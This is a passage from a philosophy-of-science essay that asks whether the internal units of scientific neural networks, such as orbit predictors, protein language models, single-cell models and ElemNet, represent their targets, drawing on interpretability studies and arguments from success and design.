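Testing on new images from the same collection doesn't expose the problem, because the new images contain the same patterns. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone, and these also reached about 92.5% accuracy on fragments of new images. Networks trained on random pixels reached about 50%.

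This experiment may exaggerate how much the pixels reveal. The search chose them using the original network's answer to the whole image, so the choice of pixels could indicate that answer. A new network might learn which positions the search tends to keep for ships. Even if a network can classify an image from these pixels alone, it may not rely on them when it has the whole image. One network classified a set of fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but others got only 26–29% of the same fragments right, so many different sets of pixels seem to be enough to classify an image.

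A correct label may not settle what a unit represents. Suppose researchers find a unit that responds to bamboo and raises the score for "panda", and they accurately label it "bamboo". Bamboo is connected to pandas themselves, since they eat it. Another unit might raise the same score by responding to the blurred background in wildlife photographs, which comes from the photographer's lens. Nothing in the network distinguishes these cases. People can tell them apart because they know something about pandas and cameras.

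### Orbits without Newton's law

With photographs it is hard to say what a network ought to have learned. Planetary orbits make a cleaner test because physicists know the law behind them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that predicts orbits well could contain something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's, or neither.

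In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems.

The researchers didn't probe its hidden layers for the force, because a probe can't show which of several possible descriptions of a system the network uses. They examined how the network learned new tasks instead:

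1. They chose a quantity that depends only on what matters in Newton's mechanics, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these make up the system's state.
2. They trained the network a little further on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. They looked at its answers for other cases. A network that works with the Newtonian state should give similar answers for similar states.
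4. They repeated this for 100 sets of examples, and compared the results with those of a reference model that received the state directly.

The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force itself and used a computer search to find a simple formula that matched its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the reference model every time.

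Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which visibly pull each other around. It did about as badly, and the search returned a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$. This result answers a possible objection to the first test, that the planets' orbits don't contain the information it required. A light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow almost the same path around a massive sun, so their positions reveal almost nothing about the planet's mass, and the force depends on that mass.

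The results are good evidence that the network doesn't generalise as if it had Newton's law, but weaker evidence about what its components represent. A network could contain a unit that represents the force even if further training on a new task doesn't make use of it. A network that doesn't represent the force could still have components that represent other features of an orbit.

Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to report the position of every piece. The boards it reported were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The network seems to have recovered mainly the details of the position that it needed to predict the next move.

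### How the design changes what a network finds

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label. At the start of training, the labels of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, so the network had to learn which places were close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the network, the best linear probe explained only about 86% of the variation in position, and a network without an accurate map of positions can't calculate accurate distances or forces.

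They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves and added random errors to the past positions during training. Without these added errors, small mistakes in a prediction quickly grew and could send the predicted path into the sun. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

The number of positions matters because of how Newton's mechanics works over short intervals of time. A planet's next position is approximately

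$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity, where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time step. Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where its speed and acceleration are also 1, and the time step is 0.2. When it is at the point (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would put its horizontal coordinate at 1.020. Gravity reduces this by 1 × 0.2² = 0.040, giving 0.980, which is correct to three decimal places. So two positions and the force are enough to predict the next position. A network given 100 positions could instead fit the whole ellipse and predict the next position along it.

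The probes matched this expectation. The table gives the share of variation that the best linear probe explained.

| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 90% | about 99.8% |

The 90% figures call for caution. Force and ellipse are both closely related to the planet's position, so a probe can partly reconstruct either one from either network. A researcher who got 90% from a single network, with nothing to compare it with, might easily have concluded that the network represented the force.

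Liu and colleagues used a simpler setting than Vafa and colleagues did. Each sequence had one planet, and the strength of the sun's pull was always the same, so the networks never encountered different masses. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes alone, so their networks might still fail the test of learning new tasks.

The networks given more of the past predicted better but contained a less precise version of the force, so selecting networks for accuracy wouldn't have led anyone to Newton's law of gravitation. Liu and colleagues regard the ellipse as curve-fitting and the force as closer to real physics. This distinction matters a great deal for explaining why planets move as they do, but less for whether a component has a meaning. The length of an orbit is as much a feature of the planet's motion as the force is, so a component that encodes it also represents an aspect of the target.

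Liu and colleagues knew in advance from Newton's mechanics that two positions would be enough. They acknowledge that their probes also required them to know what to look for. Scientists who study proteins or cells usually don't have a complete law to compare a network with.

### Checking features against biology

Biologists have databases and experiments that don't depend on the network. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used them to check the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model trained only on proteins' amino acid sequences. They trained sparse autoencoders to divide the activity of each of its six 320-neuron layers into 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records such things as where a protein binds to other molecules.

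They scored each pairing of a feature with a concept by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's active positions that carry the concept's label, and $R$ is the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once. A pairing counted if it scored above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000.

Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts. At most 46 single neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered at most 15 concepts. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure. None of the features then matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched particular amino acids, which the model receives as input. So the biological matches depend on what ESM-2 learned.

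The standard for a match was fairly low. A feature active in every labelled region could pass even if almost two thirds of its active positions lay outside those regions. But some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. It was strongly active in a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot. A second database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern, so in this case reading the network led to a correct claim about a protein.

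But InterPro also relies heavily on patterns in sequences, so agreement with it is better evidence about a protein's sequence than about what the protein does in a cell. Simon and Zou mention evidence that protein language models mainly store which amino acids tend to change together in evolution, not the physics of folding. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, similarly cautions that a match between attention and a protein's folded structure doesn't prove that the model relies on that structure to make its predictions. In some parts of protein models, up to 63% of the strong attention links join amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, against 1.3% expected by chance.

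Geneformer and scGPT are networks that each learned from the gene activity of roughly 30 million cells. Biologists want to know whether such networks capture regulation, which is how proteins called transcription factors turn particular genes up or down. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. He checked whether the 20 genes that most activated each feature shared an entry in any of five biological databases more often than chance would explain. They did for 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's. A laboratory experiment can be a harder test than a database.

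He then switched off 50 well-labelled features in Geneformer, one at a time. Switching off a typical feature changed the network's output 2.36 times as much for genes that fit the feature's label as for other genes. This is a success by the usual standards of interpretability research, because the labels described something the network used.

To test whether the features had captured regulation, Kendiukhov used results from CRISPRi, a technique for turning down a chosen gene in living cells. If they had, turning down a transcription factor should have specifically affected the features for the genes it controls. This happened for only 3 of 48 transcription factors, and for 5 of 48 when he included cells from several tissues.

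*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) used CRISPRi to check the connections between features as well. Across 282,250 pairs of genes, the connections predicted the direction of the effect correctly 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predicted and actual effect sizes were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.038. Of 599 genes tested separately, 36 seemed to affect the genes that the network's connections pointed to, but about 30 would pass the test by chance.

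These features still concern cells. Genes that belong to the same process tend to be active together, and many features seem to stand for such groups. But genes can be active together without one controlling another, just as street lamps and car headlights come on at the same time. Someone who read a feature as "the genes that this factor controls" would have made a mistake that the tests on the network didn't reveal.

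The result supports Kieval's complaint, because successful interventions on Geneformer did not settle the question about regulation. But the interventions were not entirely misdirected, because without labelled features there would have been no specific claim for the experiments on cells to refute.

### Why an independent check is not direct assessment

Suppose "the air is saturated" and "the sensor shows 100" fit a unit equally well on every day in the station's records. Meteorologists can't use probes or interventions on the network to tell which description is right, because both give the unit the same value for every input. They need to find a day when only one description is true, which requires a second humidity sensor next to the first. If the unit stays active while the second sensor shows dry air, it is tracking the first sensor's output, not the moisture.

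A check of this kind takes a claim about the target that follows from an interpretation of the network but isn't already guaranteed by the data, and compares it with evidence that came from neither the network nor its training data. The CRISPRi experiments meet this standard well. The Swiss-Prot labels meet it in part, because ESM-2 wasn't trained on them, but some of them reflect the same sequence patterns that the model learned from.

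Labeling a model's features doesn't by itself show that they concern the world rather than only the data. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that AI agents based on GPT-5 have written detailed biological descriptions of all 16,384 features from a newer protein model. Biologists still have to find out which of these descriptions are true of proteins. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) more cautiously proposes using features from protein models to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

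Someone who directly assesses a model may use some ordinary background knowledge. Comparing features with an existing database is a borderline case, because the database is background knowledge that others have already collected. But installing a second sensor is research on the atmosphere, and reducing a gene's expression is research on cells. Even someone who understood every step of the network's computation would still need to do this research, for much the same reason that Sullivan's link uncertainty would remain if opacity were removed.

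Such checks also cannot settle what many features represent. Fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou extracted from ESM-2 match Swiss-Prot concepts. The rest may represent undescribed biology, quirks of the training data, or nothing.

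## Indirect evidence from layers, distributed coding, success and design

Nobody can check every feature of a protein model in a laboratory or test every hidden unit of a forecasting network. We may not need to if general facts about networks give us reason to expect that their components have meanings. The relevant facts are that networks process their inputs in layers, spread information over many units, and often predict well, and that engineers sometimes build scientific theory into their design. Duede examined the arguments from layers and from distributed coding and rejected both. Other philosophers have argued from success and from design.

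### ElemNet and the periodic table

Materials science offers an unusually specific example of the argument from layers. *ElemNet* (Jha, Ward and colleagues, 2018) presents a 17-layer network that predicts a compound's formation enthalpy from its chemical formula alone. Formation enthalpy is the energy that the elements absorb or release when they combine, and a strongly negative value usually means the compound is stable. The input is a list of 86 numbers, one for each element in the data. For titanium dioxide (TiO₂), the number is 1/3 for titanium, 2/3 for oxygen and zero for the other 84 elements.

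The network learned from about 276,000 compounds whose energies scientists had calculated with density functional theory, a method based on quantum mechanics. Its average error on new compounds was 0.050 electronvolts per atom. The best conventional model that Jha and colleagues tried had an average error of 0.071, using 145 physical attributes chosen by experts.

To find out why the network did so well, the researchers fed it pure elements and simple compounds and recorded the activations in three of its layers. They then plotted each layer's activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

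| Layer | Pure elements | One metal atom with one sulfur or chlorine atom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cluster by their group in the periodic table, and several groups are in order | cluster by the groups of their elements |
| 2 | groups still visible, order less clear | charge-balanced compounds move closer together |
| 8 | groups almost unrecognisable | some balanced compounds cluster, with exceptions |

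A compound is charge-balanced if its atoms give up as many electrons as they take. Lithium gives up one electron and chlorine takes one, so LiCl is balanced. CaS is also balanced because calcium gives up two and sulfur takes two. Jha and colleagues suggested that the network's early layers respond to which elements are present and the later ones to how elements interact. They emphasised that nobody had given the network any information about the periodic table.

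The result for the first layer is solid, and it has a simple explanation. The input for a pure element $e$ is a single 1 among zeros, so the first layer's activations are

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_e + b)$$

where $w_e$ lists the weights leading from that element's input and $b$ lists the biases. Elements with similar activations therefore tend to have similar weights, and the network will treat a compound in much the same way if one of them replaces the other. Potassium and rubidium really can replace each other in many compounds, so the weights reflect a fact about chemistry.

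But a drawing made by principal component analysis can't show what any single unit stands for. Suppose one unit holds the amount of alkali metal in a compound and another holds the amount of halogen. If we rotate the activations so that each unit holds a mixture of the two amounts, the distances between compounds don't change, and the analysis produces the same drawing even though neither unit stands for a single amount any more.

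The later layers are also harder to interpret. Charge-balanced compounds usually have lower formation enthalpies, as Jha and colleagues point out. A layer that simply sorted compounds by their enthalpy would therefore also bring LiCl and CaS together, and later layers have to do something like this for the output to be right. To show that a layer tracks charge balance itself, chemists would need compounds for which the two properties disagree, such as balanced compounds with unusually high enthalpies. (The fading of the groups by layer 8 needs some caution too. The training data contained no pure elements, because their formation enthalpy is zero by definition, so these were unfamiliar inputs.)

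The network's predictions provide mixed evidence about charge balance. Jha and colleagues ran it on about 450 million hypothetical formulas. It predicted that NaF₈ and KF₆ would be stable, although sodium and potassium each give up one electron and every fluorine atom takes one. But its predicted three-element compounds had realistic charges and included NaY₂F₇ and KY₂F₇, which chemists had already made.

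Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *XElemNet*, studied a later version of the network through its predictions. They tried 19 mixing ratios for each of the 3,655 possible pairs of elements and checked whether the ratio with the lowest predicted enthalpy made chemical sense. They also trained a decision tree to imitate the network, to see which elements mattered most to its predictions. The results mostly agreed with known chemistry, which strengthens the case that the network as a whole tracks chemical facts. But Wang and colleagues interpreted the decision tree, not the hidden units, and a tree can reproduce a network's predictions without sharing any of its parts.

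### Three arguments from layers

Researchers often say that deep networks build complex features out of simple ones, but Duede considers three ways to support this idea and accepts none of them. On this view, the early layers of an image network detect edges, later layers combine edges into eyes and noses, and the last layer combines those into faces. If networks in general work this way, then hidden units have meanings because each has a place in a hierarchy of meaningful parts.

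The first kind of indirect evidence comes from comparing networks with the visual cortex. Kieval notes that many studies have found correspondences between the layers of convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, and the stages of visual processing in primates. If cells in the cortex represent edges, and units in a network behave like those cells, the units may represent edges too.

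This gives some support to the claim about image networks. However, a network's likeness to a brain is direct evidence that it models the brain well. To conclude that it richly represents birds or faces, we would also have to know what the brain's cells represent. The argument also doesn't extend to ElemNet, which doesn't take images as input, has fully connected layers, and performs a task with no known counterpart in the visual cortex.

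Saliency maps, the second kind of support, fail because the same map fits many accounts of what the layers do. The drawings of ElemNet's layers have the same weakness.

The third is mathematical. A network is a set of functions nested inside one another, so it literally composes its output in stages. But the stages of a calculation don't need to mean anything. Consider two ways to convert 20 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit:

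- Multiply by 1.8 to get 36, then add 32 to get 68.
- Multiply by 9 to get 180, add 160 to get 340, then divide by 5 to get 68.

In the first calculation, 36 is the number of Fahrenheit degrees above freezing. In the second, 340 is five times the final answer and isn't a temperature on any scale people use. Both calculations compose simple functions and give the same result for every temperature. Duede is therefore right that nested functions aren't evidence of nested meanings.

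A better version of the argument would appeal to the benefits of depth. Jha and colleagues found that their networks became more accurate as they added layers, overtaking the best conventional model at ten layers and levelling off at 17. They took this as a sign that deeper networks learn new features. If chemistry has a layered structure, in which properties of elements determine interactions and interactions determine energies, a layered network might do well because its layers match that structure. But extra layers also let a network divide its input space into more flat-sided regions, which helps it fit complicated functions of any kind. We would expect the improvement on either explanation.

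### Two readings of distributed coding

In a distributed code, many units together represent each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. Such codes can represent many things with few units. Giving each of ElemNet's 86 elements its own unit takes 86 units, but seven units that can each be on or off have $2^7 = 128$ patterns, more than enough for all the elements. One might therefore expect a network with a distributed code to represent its target in great detail.

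Whether this makes the network richly representational depends on whether its units have meanings of their own. If they do, one unit might stand for "metal" and another for "gives up electrons easily", and the pattern for sodium would be a list of sodium's properties. Such a network would be richly representational, but the claim that its units have meanings is only an assumption here, and the fact that many units are active at once isn't evidence for it.

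On the other reading, only the whole pattern has a meaning. Suppose the seven units encode each element's atomic number in binary. Sodium has atomic number 11, which is 8 + 2 + 1, so its pattern is 0001011. Magnesium is 12, which is 8 + 4, so its pattern is 0001100. Each pattern identifies exactly one element, but the unit for the fours is on for a group of elements that is of no use in chemistry. The group contains elements 4 to 7 (beryllium to nitrogen), 12 to 15 (magnesium to phosphorus), 20 to 23 (calcium to vanadium) and so on.

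Both codes are distributed, so learning that a network uses a distributed code doesn't tell us whether its units have meanings. Duede is right to reject the argument. But the second reading isn't evidence against rich representation, because a chemist with the list of patterns could read every one. If groups of units count as components, as they have throughout, this network may contain many components with meanings. We could conclude that it has few only if we counted just single units.

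### Would success be a miracle?

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories weren't at least approximately true. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom and co-authors have extended this "no-miracles argument" to AI. Their main example is AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, half of its predictions placed the protein's backbone to within 0.96 ångströms, about the width of an atom. They argue that it would be surprising if a network could do this while badly misrepresenting proteins. They claim only that people who accept the traditional argument should also accept the AI version, not that the traditional argument is sound.

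The argument needs more than the premises that accurate models usually succeed and inaccurate ones usually fail. It also matters how common accurate models are. If $A$ means that a model accurately represents its target and $S$ means that it predicts successfully, Bayes's theorem gives

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \neg A)\,\big(1 - P(A)\big)}$$

Nobody can observe $P(A)$ directly, but we can estimate it from the share of models that succeed. Suppose that 420 out of 1,000 scientific networks predict well, and that accurate networks succeed 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 10% of the time. Then

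$$0.9\,P(A) + 0.1\,\big(1 - P(A)\big) = 0.42$$

which makes $P(A)$ equal to 0.4. Of the 400 accurate networks, 360 succeed, and of the 600 inaccurate ones, 60 do. A successful network is therefore accurate with a probability of 360/420, or 86%.

If inaccurate networks succeed more often, say 40% of the time, the same 420 successes imply that only 40 of the 1,000 networks are accurate. Of those 40, 36 succeed, so the probability that a successful network is accurate falls to 36/420, or about 9%. Scientists also tend to publish the networks that work, so successes are probably overrepresented in the literature, which would make accurate networks seem more common than they are.

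So the argument depends heavily on how easily a network can succeed without representing its target accurately, which varies with the test. A network can do well on familiar kinds of cases by exploiting patterns that hold only in its data, as the image classifiers did by relying on a few background pixels. Doing well on unfamiliar kinds of cases this way is much harder.

ElemNet passed a test of the harder kind. Jha and colleagues removed all 561 compounds containing both titanium and oxygen from the training data and retrained the network. Its average error on the removed compounds was 0.138 electronvolts per atom, while the energies of those compounds typically differ from their own average by 0.478. The conventional model with physical attributes had an error of 0.198, even though those attributes gave it information about how titanium and oxygen resemble other elements. ElemNet had to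 learn such similarities from other compounds. The no-miracles argument is fairly convincing here, because it is hard to see how the network could have done this without tracking real chemical similarities.

But Rowbottom and co-authors apply the no-miracles argument to the prediction-producing machinery as a whole, and they accept that it doesn't reveal *how* AlphaFold2 represents proteins. A network in which 5% of the units tracked chemical similarity and the rest meant nothing could predict just as well as one in which every unit had a meaning, much as the lattice gas gets a fluid's flow right. So even if the argument is sound, it supports the claim that a network represents its target accurately, but not that it does so richly.

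The original version also assumed that networks can contain representations, much as brains do. Boge denies this, since he thinks a network has no content unless people interpret it. In the talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom raised two doubts about whether the argument was as plausible as the traditional one, and introduced the concept of a *quasi-representation* in response. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) develops the new version. A quasi-representation is something that would count as a representation if it were *about* anything. One example in the paper is GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting. If a unit in such a system always matched the humidity at some place, and later layers used it accordingly, it would be a plausible quasi-representation of humidity, even for someone who denies that a network's states can be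 about the weather.

This makes the argument easier to accept and keeps much of what matters for richness. Duede already uses the input and output layers to establish what a network is about, so the remaining question is how much of the interior matches the target. Quasi-representations could provide that match. However, the notion in *Explaining AI's successes* is deliberately thin, so that people who don't believe successful theories are true can accept it. The argument concludes that successful networks contain quasi-representations, but leaves open what share of their components would qualify.

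### Theory built into the design

Kieval doubts that networks with a general-purpose design represent their targets, because scientists have no practice of interpreting the networks' parts. He thinks scientists can partly make up for this by building theory into the design. This restricts what training can produce, so they don't need to interpret the network's insides afterward. He calls this *indirect characterization*.

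AlphaFold2 is again the example. Its designers knew that distances in space obey the triangle inequality. For any three amino acids $i$, $j$ and $k$ in a protein,

$$d_{ik} \le d_{ij} + d_{jk}$$

If amino acids $i$ and $j$ are 5 ångströms apart and $j$ and $k$ are 6 apart, then $i$ and $k$ can't be more than 11 apart. A network that estimated each distance separately might return 5, 6 and 14, which no protein could have. AlphaFold2 keeps a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids, and updates the list for $i$ and $k$ using the lists for pairs that involve a third amino acid, $j$. This steers it towards consistent distances but doesn't guarantee them.

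Kieval argues that if a design fits what scientists know about the target, they have some reason to believe that the trained network tracks real structure and not just accidents of the data. This reason is *defeasible*, meaning that later evidence could overturn it, and it depends on the case. For example, the triangle inequality is a good constraint for distances between amino acids but would be a poor one for flight prices, because a direct flight often costs more than two connecting ones.

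We can also learn something about individual components from a model's design, which we can't do from general arguments about layers or success. AlphaFold2 has a separate list of numbers for each pair of amino acids, so anyone who knows the design knows which pair a given number belongs to. This is only part of the number's meaning, because we still don't know which property of the pair it represents. It could be the distance between the two amino acids, whether they evolved together, or a mixture of things that biologists have no name for. Later layers can also move information around, so the connection between a list and its pair may not be exclusive.

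ElemNet is nearly the opposite of AlphaFold2, because Jha and colleagues deliberately gave it no knowledge of chemistry beyond the list of elements. They presented this independence from expert knowledge as an advantage. By Kieval's standard, we have much weaker grounds for thinking that ElemNet represents its target. Yet it beat the conventional model with 145 physical attributes, even on the titanium compounds it had never seen, so scientists can't treat a lack of built-in theory as a sign that a network has learned nothing general. The comparison isn't a fair test of Kieval's view, because the two models also used different learning methods. The orbit experiments are a fairer test, because the same kind of network contained a more precise version of the force when researchers restricted how much of the past it received.

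Kieval himself says that the internal representations of a well-designed network remain largely inaccessible. Characterizing them indirectly therefore supports the claim that the network represents its target, but only partly supports the claim that most of its components have meanings.

### Why training may produce a patchwork

The arguments from success and design both suggest that a network which predicts well has probably found some real structure in its target. Freeborn gives reasons to expect that this structure is usually fragmented. A student could prepare for an arithmetic test by memorising hundreds of sums, or by learning how to carry digits. Freeborn thinks that networks tend to resemble the first student, for three reasons:

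1. **Patchworks are available.** A large network can fit its data by dealing with different regions of the input separately. Networks have even memorised completely random labels.
2. **Training finds them early.** Training makes small changes that reduce the loss, so it is likely to find solutions that work locally before it finds a general rule.
3. **They are stable.** Once every training example has the right answer, the loss gives almost no push towards a simpler solution.

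The third reason is easiest to see in the training rule. Each step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$, and when the loss is close to its minimum this is close to zero. Engineers can add a penalty for large weights, called weight decay:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

With weight decay, each step also moves the weights by $-2\eta\lambda\theta$, even after the network has learned all the training examples. Freeborn argues that this pressure led the network for modular addition to replace its memorised answers with the method based on rotation. Without weight decay, it would have gone on memorising. It also helped that modular addition has a simple rule to find, which isn't true of every target.

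As a contrast, Freeborn cites research by Nikankin and colleagues on how large language models do arithmetic. These models had no special pressure to find a simple rule for sums, and they used a collection of separate tricks. For example, some neurons activate when a number is within a certain range.

Freeborn's argument weakens the no-miracles argument as applied to success on ordinary tests. If patchworks are easy to find and predict well on familiar cases, success on those cases is common among networks that haven't found the general structure of their targets. The argument is less of a problem for Kieval, because Freeborn accepts that built-in constraints can prevent patchworks. For example, some networks are designed so that rotating the input always rotates the output in the same way, and others are designed so that energy is always conserved.

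The components of a fragmented network can still have meanings, though. A neuron that is active for numbers between 30 and 40 has a clear one. A network made entirely of such neurons could be richly representational if richness depends only on how many components have meanings, but it would do worse on Duede's further requirement that their arrangement contribute systematically to the whole. ElemNet may be a patchwork of this kind. It handled unseen titanium compounds well but failed for formulas with a very large share of fluorine, which suggests that whatever it learned about charge didn't apply everywhere.

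Freeborn's longer paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, bears more directly on what components mean. Freeborn argues that networks often track real patterns, in the sense that they compress the data and predict better than chance, but that the variables they learn often don't correspond to the natural variables of the target. A network might predict a pendulum's motion using quantities that aren't its angle or its speed, or any simple function of them. If this is typical, people who look for components that match familiar quantities will often fail to find them, which gives Duede's doubts about rich representation some independent support. However, Freeborn is describing a tendency and allows for exceptions.

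### From no good reason to "highly idealized"

None of these general arguments shows that networks richly represent their targets. Duede (2023) concluded from this that we should think of networks as highly idealized. That conclusion needs its own defence, because a lack of reasons to believe that networks represent their targets richly isn't in itself a reason to believe that they don't.

Bayes's theorem makes the problem clear. If $R$ means that a network is richly representational and $E$ is the available evidence, then

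$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\neg R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \neg R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}$$

Suppose opacity prevents people from getting direct evidence, and the indirect evidence is equally likely whether or not the network is richly representational. Then the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds don't change. People who began undecided should remain undecided, and Duede's verdict would follow only for those who already thought rich representation unlikely.

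One reason a defender of the verdict could give for starting from low odds is the burden of proof. If a chemist says that a certain unit stands for charge balance, it is reasonable to ask for evidence. But "most of these units stand for nothing" is also a claim about the network, and is even harder to establish.

A better, positive reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on opacity, is that the loss doesn't reward readable units. The information in any layer with readable units could be mixed among those units in endlessly many ways, and other weights could often use the mixture to predict equally well. If training produced one of these arrangements at random, readable units would be extremely rare. However, training doesn't select at random, and ReLU acts on each unit separately, which may favour arrangements in which units have separate roles. The recent studies that found mostly readable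 neurons in language models suggest that it often does.

Sullivan offers another route to idealization, pointing out that networks may rely on loose correlations instead of causes and that modellers alter the data before training. People can know both things without reading any hidden units. ElemNet, for example, receives only a compound's formula, so it must give the same answer for all the minerals of titanium dioxide, including rutile and anatase, in which the same atoms are arranged differently. The database that Jha and colleagues used contained 506,115 compounds but only 275,778 different compositions, and they kept the lowest enthalpy for each composition. Anyone who looks at the input layer can see that the model leaves out crystal structure.

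ElemNet is idealized in that it leaves out crystal structure, but this omission doesn't show that the model's parts mean nothing. A linear regression on the same 86 inputs would also leave out crystal structure, and each of its coefficients would still have a meaning. Facts about a model's inputs can help establish what it omits, but they reveal little about its hidden components.

The verdict also leaves out intermediate cases. A network in which 40% of the components have meanings isn't richly representational, since most of its components have none, but it would be odd to group it with the lattice gas. Even a successful argument against rich representation would leave a wide range of possibilities open. A lack of evidence also doesn't justify Duede's revised 2025 claim that networks' capacity to represent is largely global.

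Perhaps we should read "highly idealized" as advice about how to treat networks, not as a description of them. There is a good case for caution, because a chemist who wrongly treats a hidden unit as meaningful may mistake a quirk of the database for a discovery about charge balance, while one who wrongly dismisses the unit may miss a real discovery but can still use the network's predictions. A cautious chemist would not draw conclusions about compounds from a hidden unit without separate evidence from calculations or experiments.

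But someone who suspends judgement would follow the same advice, so the advice doesn't favour Duede's verdict. Suspending judgement also has a practical advantage. Chemists who assumed from the start that ElemNet's units mean nothing would have little reason to search for compounds that could separate charge balance from low enthalpy.
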